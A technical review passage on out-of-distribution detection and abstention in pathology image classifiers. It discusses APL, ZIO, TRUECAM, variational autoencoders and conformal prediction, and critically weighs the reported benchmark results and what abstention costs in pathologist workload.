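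A contrastive loss pulls patches of the same tissue together in the embedding and pushes patches of different tissues apart. In 2023, researchers used prototypes to guide such a loss on colorectal tissue. The GLVQ loss similarly rewards closeness to the right class and distance from the wrong ones, but it compares each patch with only two prototypes at a time.

Neither the clustering nor the loss gives a classifier a reason to refuse a patch.

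### Prototypes of blur, pen marks and folds

The methods so far need labelled examples of each class. Agasi, Gourley and colleagues (2026), in *The APL Doesn't Fall Far from the Tree*, look for prototypes of artefacts without any labels. Their method, Artefact Prototype Learning (APL), takes patch embeddings from a pathology foundation model and pools them across a hospital's slides. It then ranks the patches by three measures of oddity:

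- the angle between the patch's embedding and the average embedding
- the average angle to its 20 nearest neighbours
- the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of all patches

APL takes the patches in the top 1% on at least two measures, groups similar ones, and averages each group into an artefact prototype. It also takes the half of the patches that are more ordinary by Mahalanobis distance and clusters them into eight tissue prototypes.

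APL then computes a margin for each patch, which is the patch's highest similarity to an artefact prototype minus its highest similarity to a tissue prototype. It labels patches with a margin above 0.1 as artefact and those with a margin below 0.02 as tissue, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A simple classifier trained on the labelled patches then gives every patch a probability of being an artefact.

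The margin compares two kinds of prototype, much as LVQ does. Like any score based on a difference, it doesn't show how high either similarity is. A patch with a similarity of 0.30 to the nearest artefact prototype and 0.35 to the nearest tissue prototype gets a margin of −0.05, so APL labels it tissue even though it resembles neither.

Agasi and colleagues tested APL on 15 held-out ovarian cancer slides from Edinburgh. Artefacts covered about 11% of the patches. APL reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for HistoART, a foundation model fine-tuned on labelled artefacts, and 0.66 for GrandQC, an older supervised tool.

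They put more weight on the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold loosens until it catches every artefact. Random guessing would give an AUPRC equal to the artefacts' share of the patches. APL scored 0.75 and HistoART 0.69, but with only 15 slides the margins of error overlap almost entirely. The scores for individual kinds of artefact differ much more.

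| Artefact | Random guessing | HistoART | APL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.056 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Dark spots | 0.030 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Slide edges | 0.002 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Pen marks | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Empty background | 0.014 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Folds | 0.006 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Blood | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

Few of the tests described so far report results for real folds separately. The test of APL does, and APL beats random guessing on folds and blood, but not by enough to be useful. The paper reports that folds made up 0.6% of artefact patches and blood 0.7%, but the scores for random guessing suggest that these are shares of all patches, which would make each about one in twenty artefact patches.

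A likely reason for the failure is that a fold is still stained tissue. The angle to the average embedding, the most consistent of the three measures, mostly picked out blur. If few folds are odd enough to become candidates, no prototype represents them, and the prototype nearest to a fold will be a tissue prototype.

APL also flagged dead tissue, which is real tissue and can matter for a diagnosis. HistoART made a similar mistake with fat.

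The method did not transfer well to slides from elsewhere. Agasi and colleagues ran the version fitted in Edinburgh on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), which came from 11 sites and a different make of scanner. Its AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.84 for a version fitted on the new slides and 0.92 for HistoART. On these slides, the Mahalanobis distance tended to rank artefacts as more ordinary than clean tissue (AUROC 0.39). Refitting needs no labels, so a hospital could do it cheaply, but it would still have to outline some artefacts to check whether the refitted version worked.

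### A name and one slide per class

ZIO, short for "Zero-Shot-Informed One-Shot", represents the familiar classes instead of the artefacts. Kahya and colleagues built it on foundation models trained on pathology images paired with text. These models give an image and a matching description similar embeddings, so a text description can serve as a class's prototype.

For the text prototype, ZIO puts the name of a diagnosis and its synonyms into short template sentences, such as one stating that the image shows lung adenocarcinoma, and averages the embeddings. For the image prototype, it uses a single slide of that diagnosis. It then averages the two prototypes and rescales the result to length one. ZIO requires no training beyond that of the foundation model.

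ZIO scores a new slide by its highest cosine similarity to any class prototype. For embeddings of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a squared distance of 0.2. ZIO's rule is therefore the distance limit that LVQ can use, applied to untrained prototypes. Unlike RelSim, it does not use the second-nearest class.

The averaging makes a slide match both the words and the example. If *t* is the text prototype, *v* the image prototype and *z* the new slide, the similarity to the combined prototype is

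(*z*·*t* + *z*·*v*) / ‖*t* + *v*‖.

Suppose the similarity between *t* and *v* is 0.6, which makes the denominator 1.79. A slide with similarities of 0.80 to the text and 0.96 to the image scores 0.98. A slide with similarities of 0 and 0.80, which might share a stain with the example but not a disease, scores only 0.45.

The slide-level version uses TITAN, which gives a whole slide one embedding, and the patch-level version uses CONCH, which gives each patch its own. Most patches on a cancer slide don't show the cancer, so the patch-level version builds the image prototype from the ten patches that best match the text. To score a new slide, it averages the ten highest patch similarities for each class and takes the highest average.

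Kahya and colleagues compared the combined prototype with separate text and image scores. In a patch-level test with meningiomas as the foreign slides, the combined prototype had an AUROC of 0.887. Averaging the two separate scores gave 0.828, and taking the higher one gave 0.760. The gap may arise because, with separate scores, the text can match one class on ten patches while the image matches another class on ten different patches.

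### Foreign cancers

The evaluation used over 14,700 slides from five public collections. That total seems to include 649 brain tumour slides twice, because two of the brain sets are also part of a third, so the number of different slides is closer to 14,100.

In the main test, the familiar slides came from CPTAC, an American cancer collection, and showed the two most common types of non-small-cell lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The foreign slides showed other cancers and came from CPTAC, TCGA and PLCO, a cancer screening trial. The table gives ZIO's AUROC for the cancers that came from more than one collection.

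| Foreign cancer | Collection | Slide-level | Patch-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma (brain) | CPTAC | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| | TCGA | 0.991 | 0.987 |
| Colon | CPTAC | 0.987 | 0.812 |
| | TCGA | 0.967 | 0.917 |
| | PLCO | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| Pancreas | CPTAC | 0.966 | 0.965 |
| | TCGA | 0.972 | 0.888 |
| Breast | CPTAC | 0.951 | 0.866 |
| | TCGA | 0.955 | 0.901 |
| | PLCO | 0.957 | 0.964 |

The slide-level version did well even on its two hardest sets, cancer of the womb lining (0.937) and melanoma (0.945). Kahya and colleagues had classed both as easier than cancers of the colon, pancreas and breast, which they expected to be hard because many of them form glands as lung adenocarcinoma does.

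A detector with a good AUROC can still accept many slides it should reject. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the lung cancers, the slide-level version accepts 5% of the CPTAC glioblastomas, 19% of the pancreatic cancers, 25% of the breast cancers and 38% of the womb cancers. The patch-level version accepts 80% of the CPTAC colon cancers.

The results also depend on which slide is chosen as the example. All these figures are averages over 30 random choices. For the CPTAC colon cancers, the patch-level AUROC varied between choices with a standard deviation of 0.095, so a hospital with an unlucky example could do much worse than the average. Using more slides per class helps more in the cases where ZIO is weak. With 50 slides per class, the AUROC for those colon cancers rose from 0.812 to 0.850, and the standard deviation fell to 0.026. Kahya and colleagues call the gains from more slides marginal,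 which is true where ZIO already does well.

### What the 40 rivals had to work with

Kahya and colleagues report that ZIO beat 40 other detectors in every comparison. Because all the detectors started from the same embeddings, the team credits ZIO's method for the gap rather than the foundation models. But the other detectors used the embeddings only indirectly. They worked with the outputs and internal values of a ResNet-18, a network designed for images, which the team had first trained to tell the two lung cancers apart from the embeddings.

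Such a network is not trained to keep information that does not help separate two lung cancers. ZIO skips this step, as do its two simpler versions, one using only the text prototype and the other only the image prototype. The table compares slide-level AUROCs.

| Foreign slides | Max. softmax | Mahalanobis | Text only | Image only | ZIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreas, CPTAC | 0.809 | 0.911 | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.966 |
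| Glioblastoma, CPTAC | 0.775 | 0.949 | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.989 |
| Colon, PLCO | 0.779 | 0.949 | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.988 |
| Breast, TCGA | 0.781 | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.929 | 0.955 |
| Pancreas, TCGA | 0.807 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.963 | 0.972 |

The image-only version only measures similarity to one slide per class, yet it beats the Mahalanobis score in four of the five rows, even though the Mahalanobis score uses a network trained on 1,293 slides. Much of ZIO's lead over the other methods therefore probably comes from using the original embeddings. Combining text and image adds one to three points over the better of the two.

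The competing detectors scored so low at patch level that the set-up seems to be at fault. One set of unfamiliar slides had an immunohistochemical stain, which marks particular proteins and looks very different from H&E. On these slides, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 0.434, worse than guessing, and the Mahalanobis score had 0.549. ZIO's text prototype alone reached 0.998 with the same patch embeddings, so the embeddings evidently contained the information needed to detect the stain, and the steps before the competing detectors had lost it.

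Kahya and colleagues chose the ResNet-18 because most of the detectors were designed for such networks. Some need the network's internal values, but the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores do not. The paper does not include a Mahalanobis score computed on TITAN embeddings from the same 1,293 slides, which would be a much fairer comparison. ZIO has a clear practical advantage because it needs one slide per class, while the other detectors needed a trained classifier.

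### Other conditions of the same organ

A lung classifier is more likely to receive an unusual lung slide than a slide of a brain tumour, so Kahya and colleagues also tested foreign slides from the lung. The familiar slides again showed the two common cancers, but this time came from TCGA. For each set, the table shows the slide-level AUROCs of ZIO and the best of the five competing methods they list.

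| Foreign lung slides | Collection | ZIO | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless findings, such as calcium deposits or collapsed lung | GTEx | 0.976 | 0.752 |
| Harmless conditions that can resemble cancer, such as inflammation or scarring | GTEx | 0.973 | 0.818 |
| Rare lung cancers | PLCO | 0.870 | 0.797 |

The paper reports a 10–20% lead for ZIO, but the lead is about seven points for the rare cancers, where a mistake would also do the most harm. The paper gives no FPR95 for these slides, but under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, an AUROC of 0.870 means that about half of the rare cancers would be mistaken for common ones.

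The two GTEx results are harder to interpret because every foreign slide in this test came from a different collection than the familiar ones. GTEx gathered its tissue from people who had died, while TCGA collected tumours from patients. The slides differ in disease, handling, staining and scanning. They also differ in whether they contain cancer, so ZIO may be separating slides with cancer from slides without it, rather than detecting unfamiliar tissue.

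Foundation models encode where a slide was made. Kömen and colleagues could identify the hospital from the models' embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy, according to analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*. Training on text as well as images, as in TITAN and CONCH, lowers the risk of errors caused by these hospital signatures, but Kömen and colleagues found that it does not remove the risk.

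The main test gives some idea of how much this matters. If ZIO partly recognised collections, foreign cancers from CPTAC should be harder to detect than the same cancers from TCGA or PLCO, since the familiar slides came from CPTAC. At slide level there is no such pattern, and the AUROC for breast cancer is nearly the same for all three collections. At patch level, breast and colon cancers were much harder to detect when they came from CPTAC, with a gap of 15 points between CPTAC and PLCO for colon. Pancreatic cancer went the other way. So the slide-level results on foreign cancers look fairly sound, while some of the patch-level results may owe a good deal to the collection. (Different cancers within CPTAC may also come from different hospitals, which this comparison cannot rule out.)

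A direct check would apply the prototypes and threshold from one collection to the same two lung cancers from another and see whether ZIO accepts them. The paper lists 623 PLCO slides of these cancers but gives no result for them. Its claim that ZIO generalises to outside collections refers to rejecting foreign slides from those collections. It remains unknown whether ZIO would also reject familiar cancers from a new hospital, as the multi-layer Mahalanobis score probably would.

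The brain tumour test avoids much of this difficulty because all its slides come from one collection, EBRAINS. Kahya and colleagues used seven rare tumour types as the familiar classes. One was haemangioblastoma, which Faust and colleagues' network had no class for and always misdiagnosed. They used slides of other tumours as the unfamiliar tissue.

| Foreign brain tumours | Slide-level AUROC | Slide-level FPR95 | Patch-level AUROC | Patch-level FPR95 |
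|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphomas and other blood-cell disorders (14 types) | 0.970 | 15% | 0.863 | 45% |
| Meningiomas (15 types) | 0.970 | 16% | 0.887 | 58% |
| All other types (118, including those above) | 0.926 | 28% | 0.749 | 71% |

This comparison is the best evidence that ZIO responds to disease, because the organ, stain and collection are the same on both sides and the slide-level version still separates most tumours. But it would accept about 600 of the 2,132 slides in the last row, or 28%. Text helped here as well, since the image prototype alone accepted 35% of those slides and the text prototype alone accepted 46%.

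The patch-level version did far worse. Kahya and colleagues suggest that a patch may lack the wider context needed to tell similar tumours apart, as with some colon diseases in Dippel and colleagues' study.

### Ten patches decide for the whole slide

Unfamiliar tissue on an otherwise familiar slide cannot cause the patch-level version of ZIO to flag the slide. This version averages only the ten best matches for each class. Adding patches to a slide can replace one of these ten with a better match, but it can never lower their average.

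On the invented slide from earlier, with 200 tumour patches and 7,800 unfamiliar ones, the ten best matches would probably all be tumour. The slide would pass, and the classifier's 390 false tumour labels on unfamiliar tissue would remain. The same problem would arise in the contamination experiments of Irmakci and colleagues. They added bladder to prostate biopsies without removing any prostate, so a slide's score could only have stayed the same or risen.

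Under this rule, a large piece of foreign tissue is more likely to pass than a small one because it has more chances to produce ten good matches. A small biopsy of a familiar cancer may be flagged because it has few clear tumour patches. Kahya and colleagues do not report results by the amount of tissue.

The slide-level version does not have this strict limit, because TITAN's embedding depends on the whole slide. A large foreign region might shift the embedding enough to trigger a warning, though a small one might not. None of the tests measured this, because they treated each slide as entirely familiar or entirely foreign.

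A developer could map the similarity ZIO computes for each patch and flag the low values, but would also need prototypes for the ordinary tissues, each made from a name and an example. With prototypes for only two lung cancers, the map would flag healthy lung, vessels and cartilage along with anything unfamiliar. The mouse-liver system of Graf and colleagues already takes a similar approach, but it needed thousands of outlined regions to learn its classes. Testing such a ZIO map would require outlines of tissue left out of training, like the apoptosis in the mouse-liver test set.

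## Detecting and abstaining at the level of the whole slide

ZIO's rule of averaging the ten best matches is one of several ways to combine thousands of patch scores into a single decision. Such a rule is needed because pathologists diagnose slides and patients, not patches. A threshold that accepts 95% of familiar patches still flags about 1,000 patches on an ordinary slide of 20,000, so one flagged patch is not enough reason to abstain on the whole slide. The rule largely determines whether a small unfamiliar region can affect the result.

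### Mean, maximum, share and attention

Suppose a detector gives every patch a score that is higher for less familiar tissue. Scores on familiar tissue follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores on unfamiliar tissue have the same spread but a mean of 3, which gives a patch-level AUROC of 0.98. The slide has 20,000 patches, 200 of them tumour, and an attention network gives each tumour patch 50 times the weight of a non-tumour patch. The table shows typical slide scores for this invented example.

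| Slide | Mean | Maximum | Patches above 3 | Attention-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tissue only | 0 | 4.0 | 27 | 0 |
| Includes 100 unfamiliar patches | 0.015 | 5.5 | 77 | 0.01 or 0.43 |
| Includes one speck of dirt scoring 8 | 0.0004 | 8 | 28 | below 0.02 |
| New stain adds 0.4 to every score | 0.4 | 4.4 | 93 | 0.4 |

The unfamiliar region covers only 0.5% of the slide, so it barely changes the mean. A slight change of stain shifts the mean about 27 times as much as the region does. The mean is better suited to detecting slides that are unfamiliar throughout, such as slides of the wrong organ.

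The maximum patch score detects the region but rises even more for a speck of dirt. It also grows with slide size. Its typical value is 2.7 for 200 familiar patches and 4.0 for 20,000, so a single threshold would flag large specimens more often than small biopsies.

Counting the patches above a threshold is one compromise. The region nearly triples the count and the dirt hardly changes it, but the new stain raises it more than the region does. Dippel and colleagues use another compromise, averaging over only the most anomalous 10% of patches. In this example, the region would raise that average by about 0.085, nearly six times as much as it raises the plain mean.

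With attention, a region's effect on the score depends on how heavily the network weights it. The score rises by 0.43 if the network weights the unfamiliar patches like tumour, and by 0.01 if it weights them like background. Training rewards attention to patches that help predict the slide label, so it doesn't teach the network to detect unfamiliar tissue. A region with little weight is unlikely to change the label, but if it contains a second, unlisted cancer, the diagnosis can be incomplete even when the label is correct.

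### Training on every patch of a slide

Multiple instance learning still requires somebody to pick the training slides, but nobody picks the patches, so training includes the folds, vessels and borders on those slides. *Using Variational Autoencoders for Out of Distribution Detection* (Sáez-Maldonado, García and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that found lymphoma in 1.6% of the lymph node biopsies taken for breast cancer. A random sample of 270 such slides, the size of the Camelyon16 training set, would contain about four with lymphoma. If the only labels are "metastasis" and "no metastasis", those four would teach the model to label lymphoma "no metastasis", which is correct but could leave a second cancer unreported.

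Slide labels are also of little use for checking how a model handles individual patches. Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues compared the attention values of several models with the true location of the tumour. TransMIL, a widely used model, located tumour patches poorly but classified slides well.

An experiment with TRUECAM, a system that distinguishes the two most common types of lung cancer, provides stronger evidence for the same point. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, found that the system was just as accurate when it kept only the 0.1% of patches that best separated the two cancers, which is 20 patches on a slide of 20,000. The slide's label can therefore be right however the model would classify the other 19,980.

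When the simplest version of TRUECAM trains on slide labels, it gives every patch the label of its slide, so normal lung beside an adenocarcinoma is labeled adenocarcinoma. TRUECAM then has to remove such patches, as described below, so the training data still needs curation, though the process is automated.

### Artificial bags and a variational autoencoder

The first benchmark of OOD detection for multiple instance learning, *On the detection of Out-Of-Distribution samples in Multiple Instance Learning* (Le Bescond, Vakalopoulou and colleagues, 2023), used artificial "bags" of about ten images each instead of whole slides. An attention model learned to recognise bags that contained at least one patch of lymph node metastasis. At test time, it also received bags containing only photographs. The table shows AUROCs for separating the photograph bags from the lymph node bags.

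| Score | Scenes | House numbers | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.303 | 0.165 | 0.371 |
| Energy | 0.354 | 0.189 | 0.444 |
| Nearest neighbour, on the combined embedding | 0.926 | 0.990 | 0.982 |

The model assigned higher confidence to house numbers than to lymph nodes, so softmax confidence detected the unfamiliar images worse than chance. The nearest-neighbour distance did well on this test, but when handwritten digits were the familiar images, its AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing was only 0.623, while a method based on the classifier's output reached 0.991. Le Bescond and colleagues concluded that no existing method was reliable across their tests. The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest, because telling tissue from house numbers is easy and no bag mixed familiar and unfamiliar images.

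Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues used real slides and built the detector into the classifier. Their model starts from patch embeddings and passes each one through a variational autoencoder. For an embedding *x*, the encoder produces a bell curve *q*(*z*|*x*) over shorter codes *z*. The model draws a code from this curve and uses it in two ways. An attention network combines the codes of all patches to classify the slide, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from its code. The model then estimates how probable the embedding is as

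*p*(*x*) ≈ *p*(*x*|*z*) · *p*(*z*) / *q*(*z*|*x*).

The factor *p*(*x*|*z*) is high when the decoder rebuilds the embedding well, and *p*(*z*) is high when the code lies close to zero, where training pushes the codes. Dividing by *q*(*z*|*x*) corrects for drawing the code from the encoder's distribution. The slide's score is the mean of −log *p*(*x*) over its patches. A simpler version uses an ordinary autoencoder and scores the slide by its mean reconstruction error.

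Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues trained these models on Camelyon16 and on Panda, a large set of prostate biopsies. They tested each model on the other organ, and on 26 lymph node slides with lymphoma and 27 prostate slides with artefacts such as blur or foreign tissue. The table gives AUROCs with embeddings from UNI, a pathology foundation model. The ordinary attention model has no built-in detector, so the AUROCs in its column are based on the entropy of its prediction.

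| Familiar slides | Unfamiliar slides | Ordinary attention model | Variational, mean | Variational, maximum | Simple autoencoder, mean | Simple autoencoder, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph node | Prostate | 0.954 | 1.000 | 0.680 | 0.992 | 0.457 |
| Prostate | Lymph node | 0.959 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Lymph node | Lymphoma | 0.899 | 0.959 | 0.828 | 0.970 | 0.848 |
| Prostate | Prostate with artefacts | 0.755 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

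The perfect scores in the first two rows come from an easy task, because lymph nodes look very different from prostate tissue. Even the ordinary model reached 0.95 without any detector. Slide size probably explains why the maximum behaves oddly. Lymph node slides yield more patches than prostate biopsies, so their maximum tends to be higher regardless of what they show. This makes foreign slides harder to detect when lymph nodes are the familiar tissue, and easier when lymph nodes are the foreign tissue.

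The lymphoma result is the most convincing, because lymphoma slides could reach this classifier in practice, and the new models beat the ordinary one on them by six or seven points.

The near-perfect separation of slides with artefacts looks too good to come from the artefacts alone. Artefacts cover at most 17.5% of any of the 27 slides, and Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues report that patch scores on these slides overlap with those on ordinary prostate. If artefacts covered 10% of a slide and scored three standard deviations higher, they would raise its mean by only 0.3 standard deviations, less than the new stain did in the invented example. That could still separate the slides if the means of ordinary slides hardly vary. But the 27 slides may also differ throughout, for instance because another laboratory prepared them. A test on clean slides from the same source would settle the question,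 but Sáez-Maldonado and colleagues do not report one. Their maps do show higher scores on the outlined artefacts, so at least part of the signal comes from the artefacts.

The added task slightly worsens classification. The new models did up to one percentage point worse than ordinary ones on lymph nodes, and the variational model did about two points worse on prostate slides with embeddings from an older network. With UNI embeddings, all the models classified prostate slides almost perfectly.

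### Comparing a slide with an altered copy

*StaDis* (Zhang, Ge and colleagues, 2025, a different team from TRUECAM's), short for "stability distance", needs no training. It makes a slightly altered copy of an image and measures how far the copy's embedding lies from the original's. It presumably relies on familiar tissue having more stable embeddings than unfamiliar tissue. In principle, it could also help with feature collapse, because two patches with the same embedding may have altered copies whose embeddings differ.

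The team tested the method on anomalous tissue, rare cases and frozen sections, which laboratories prepare quickly during an operation by freezing the tissue instead of embedding it in wax. StaDis ranked first in 23 of 38 experiments and second in another ten. These rankings do not show how many unfamiliar slides the method would fail to detect.

The three tasks also require different responses. Under Oh and colleagues' rule, a system should always flag a rare disease that has no correct label, but it should refuse a frozen section, which is a covariate shift, only if the classifier gets it wrong. Freezing affects the entire slide, so success on frozen sections is weak evidence that a system can detect small unfamiliar regions.

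### How TRUECAM filters patches and flags slides

TRUECAM extends a lung cancer classifier to discard uninformative patches, flag out-of-scope slides, and limit the error rate on the rest. The main version uses Inception-v3, a convolutional network, modified with the spectral normalisation and Gaussian process described earlier. Zhang and colleagues trained it on TCGA slides without pathologists' outlines.

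To find uninformative patches, TRUECAM sorts the embeddings of all training patches into three clusters and uses entropy to measure how evenly each cluster is split between the two cancers. One cluster contained mostly patches from adenocarcinoma slides, and another mostly those from squamous cell carcinoma slides. The third was mixed and held two thirds of all patches. TRUECAM discards the mixed cluster, trains a new network on the remaining patches, and ignores patches on new slides that fall into that cluster.

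Discarding selected patches raised accuracy by 2.8% on TCGA patients and by 8.1% on CPTAC patients. Discarding the same number of patches at random lowered accuracy, so the choice of patches matters. A pathologist who reviewed patches from two slides found that the discarded ones showed stroma, dead tissue or inflamed lung without tumour.

However, the filter is also a closed-set classifier. It may assign unfamiliar tissue to the mixed cluster and discard it, or assign it to another cluster and count it towards the diagnosis. If the filter discards a small rare cancer, the slide's result will not show that it did.

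To flag whole slides, Zhang and colleagues tried two scores. The first is 1 minus the average of the patches' highest class probabilities. The second averages the Gaussian process's uncertainty over the least uncertain patches, 20 per patient in the main analysis. Like ZIO's ten best matches, those 20 patches can all come from familiar tissue, so the second score can miss a foreign region elsewhere on the slide.

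The out-of-scope test set was 218 slides of normal lung tissue from cancer patients. These slides also came from TCGA, so a difference between collections cannot explain the results, although a difference in preparation could. The probability score reached an AUROC of 0.960 and the uncertainty score 0.910. With embeddings from foundation models, the uncertainty score did better than the probability score, reaching 0.983 with UNI and 0.993 with CONCH.

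These figures depend on the choice of out-of-scope slides. An earlier preprint, *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used cancers of other organs instead.

| Version | Out-of-scope slides | AUROC | Share caught | In-scope cases wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Cancers of other organs | 0.949 | 99% | 39% |
| Published paper | Normal lung | 0.960 | 98% | 13.1% |

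The last two columns exaggerate the difference, because the final few slides are often the hardest to catch and the preprint based its scores on 200 patches instead of 20. Even so, these results do not suggest that normal lung was harder to detect than foreign cancers, although the published paper calls it "particularly challenging". A likely reason is that normal lung gives the classifier no evidence for either cancer, so the predicted probabilities stay near 50%, while a foreign tumour may resemble one of the two cancers and get a confident label. Adding a third class for normal lung, similar to the cancer-free tissue that Ciga and colleagues added, might catch the normal slides without any detector.

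### How conformal prediction limits errors

TRUECAM sets its error limit with conformal prediction. This method turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of labels that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. For an accepted error rate *α*, it works as follows:

1. Set aside *R* cases with known diagnoses that played no part in training. For each, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.
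2. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (*R* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold.
3. For a new case, keep every label for which 1 minus its probability is no higher than the threshold.

TRUECAM used 100 calibration patients. With *α* = 0.05, the position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, so the threshold is the 96th lowest value. If that value is 0.70, a label needs a probability of at least 30% to stay. A patient with probabilities of 90% and 10% gets one label, while a patient with 60% and 40% gets both, which amounts to abstention. If the threshold were 0.40, a label would need at least 60%, and a patient with 55% and 45% would get no label.

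The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 100 calibration patients, the value for the new patient's correct label is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking. The chance that it falls in the first 96 is 96/101, or just over 95%. This holds even if the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate, although inaccurate probabilities lead to more abstentions.

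The guarantee limits the error rate across all patients, including those on whom the classifier abstains. An abstention counts as correct because a set with both labels always contains the right one. If the classifier abstains on half its patients, a 5% limit therefore allows up to 10% of its definite answers to be wrong.

The limit also applies to the average error rate across all patients. *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study on prostate biopsies, used a 20% limit for grading tumours. The overall error rate was 18%, but the rate for the second-lowest of the five grades was 26%.

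When the calibration set is small, a strict limit makes the threshold sensitive to individual patients. With 100 patients and *α* = 0.01, for example, the threshold is the single highest of the 100 values.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

Olsson and colleagues trained and calibrated their system on 7,788 biopsies from a Swedish screening trial. They tested it on another 794 from the same laboratory and scanners. Without conformal prediction, it made 14 errors in telling cancer from benign tissue. With a limit of 0.1%, it made one error and flagged 175 biopsies for review. (The rule above needs at least 999 calibration cases for such a strict limit, and the study had 837, so the team must have used a different version.)

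The guarantee failed on images from a different scanner or hospital. The researchers trained on images of 449 slides from one make of scanner and tested on images of the same slides from another, and errors exceeded the chosen limit. The guarantee also failed on slides from two other hospitals. A new scanner shifts the probabilities for every case, so they no longer rank among the calibration values as they would if both came from the same population.

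The calibration set can still expose such a shift. Olsson and colleagues compared the distribution of predictions at each new site with the distribution in the calibration set. They needed 49 slides to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the two hospitals. A hospital could run this check before it starts using a classifier. The check applies to a batch of slides, so it would not detect one rare tumour among otherwise ordinary slides.

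They also tested 179 biopsies with atypical prostate tissue, such as unusual cancers and harmless tissue that mimics cancer. Conformal prediction cut the errors from 44 to 3 by flagging 80% of the biopsies. The resulting error rate of 1.7% was still well above the 0.1% limit of the main test. All 179 biopsies were either benign or cancer, so a correct label existed for each.

Conformal prediction offers no protection when none of the available labels is correct for a slide, because no set of labels can then include the right one. When Zhang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of lung cancers and out-of-scope cases, the share of sets with the correct label fell from the intended 95% to 47.7%. This is roughly half of 95%, because about 95% of the sets for lung cancers were correct and none of the sets for out-of-scope cases could be. After TRUECAM removed 98% of the out-of-scope cases, the share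 rose to 93.1%.

To make up the rest, TRUECAM uses conformal risk control, which calibrates on a mixture that includes out-of-scope slides. If 2% of the slides that pass the detector are out of scope, the correct label must be in the set for about 97% of the others to reach 95% overall, so more of them get both labels. In tests with different mixtures, this kept the overall rate close to 95%. But the limit now depends on the calibration mixture containing the right kinds of unfamiliar slide in the right proportion, and a hospital cannot know either in advance.

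### What abstention costs

The table shows how many cases each system passed to a person and how many errors it avoided. For the lung cancers, the errors without abstention come from the original network, without any part of TRUECAM.

| Test | Passed to a person | Errors without abstention | Errors with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate, same laboratory and scanners | 175 of 794 (22%) | 14 | 1 |
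| Prostate, atypical tissue | 143 of 179 (80%) | 44 | 3 |
| Lung, TRUECAM with a 5% limit | about 15 of 89 (17%) | 14 | fewer than 4 |

A pathologist would read about 13 flagged cases for every error avoided on ordinary prostate biopsies, but only three or four on atypical ones, so abstention is more efficient where the classifier is worse.

Abstention accounted for only part of the drop in errors in the lung test. TRUECAM's modified network and patch filter had already raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%, which would cut the errors from 14 to about nine. The 15 abstentions then removed roughly five more.

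Stricter limits left many more patients without a single label. With a 1% limit and no patch filter, the lung network gave seven more patients a single correct label than a version with dropout, which Zhang and colleagues report as a 23.4% increase. That implies about 37 of 89 patients got a single correct label, and more than half got no single answer. On CPTAC, the same calculation gives about 66 of 316 patients with a single correct label, or one in five. The foundation models abstained less often, but a fixed limit can also make an accurate classifier withhold correct labels. TITAN's error rate was already below 5%, so the 5% limit left some patients with no label, although most of them would have received the right one.

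Flagging out-of-scope slides adds to the workload. Suppose a laboratory scans 1,000 slides and 20 are out of scope. At TRUECAM's published rates, the detector would catch almost all of the 20 but also flag about 128 ordinary slides, more than six for each out-of-scope slide. If conformal prediction then abstained on 17% of the remaining slides, pathologists would receive about 290 slides in total. The real number would probably be lower, because slides with ambiguous probabilities are likely to trigger both steps, and the detector would already have removed some of them.

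Sending a pathologist only the flagged regions could save time, since a fold can be checked at a glance. Software would first have to merge neighbouring patches and drop isolated ones, or a single slide could produce hundreds of spots to check. But a rule that ignored regions smaller than ten patches, each 112 micrometres wide, would drop anything under 0.125 square millimetres. In Irmakci and colleagues' worst case, foreign bladder tissue covering a quarter of that area was enough to make a model classify nearly all cancer-free biopsies as cancerous.

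These figures all come from stored slides, not from routine diagnosis. Olsson and colleagues simulated a combined workflow in which an expert read the flagged biopsies, and the AUROC for cancer rose from 0.997 to 0.999. They assumed the expert would be as accurate as usual and did not measure reading time. Zhang and colleagues state that they did not test TRUECAM with clinicians who could review or override its results.

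*Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Bertolaccini, Chiari and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which software moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Radiologists reported them sooner, but the time to a CT scan or a cancer diagnosis did not fall significantly. For pathology, the review recommends that laboratories set rules in advance for poor-quality and out-of-distribution slides, and validate each classifier on their own scanners.

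A trial of abstention would also need to look for missed disease among the slides the system accepts. If no pathologist reads those slides, nobody will notice the errors, so pathologists would have to read a random sample. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one accepted slide in 1,000 contains a missed cancer, they would have to read about 3,000 accepted slides and find no missed cancers.
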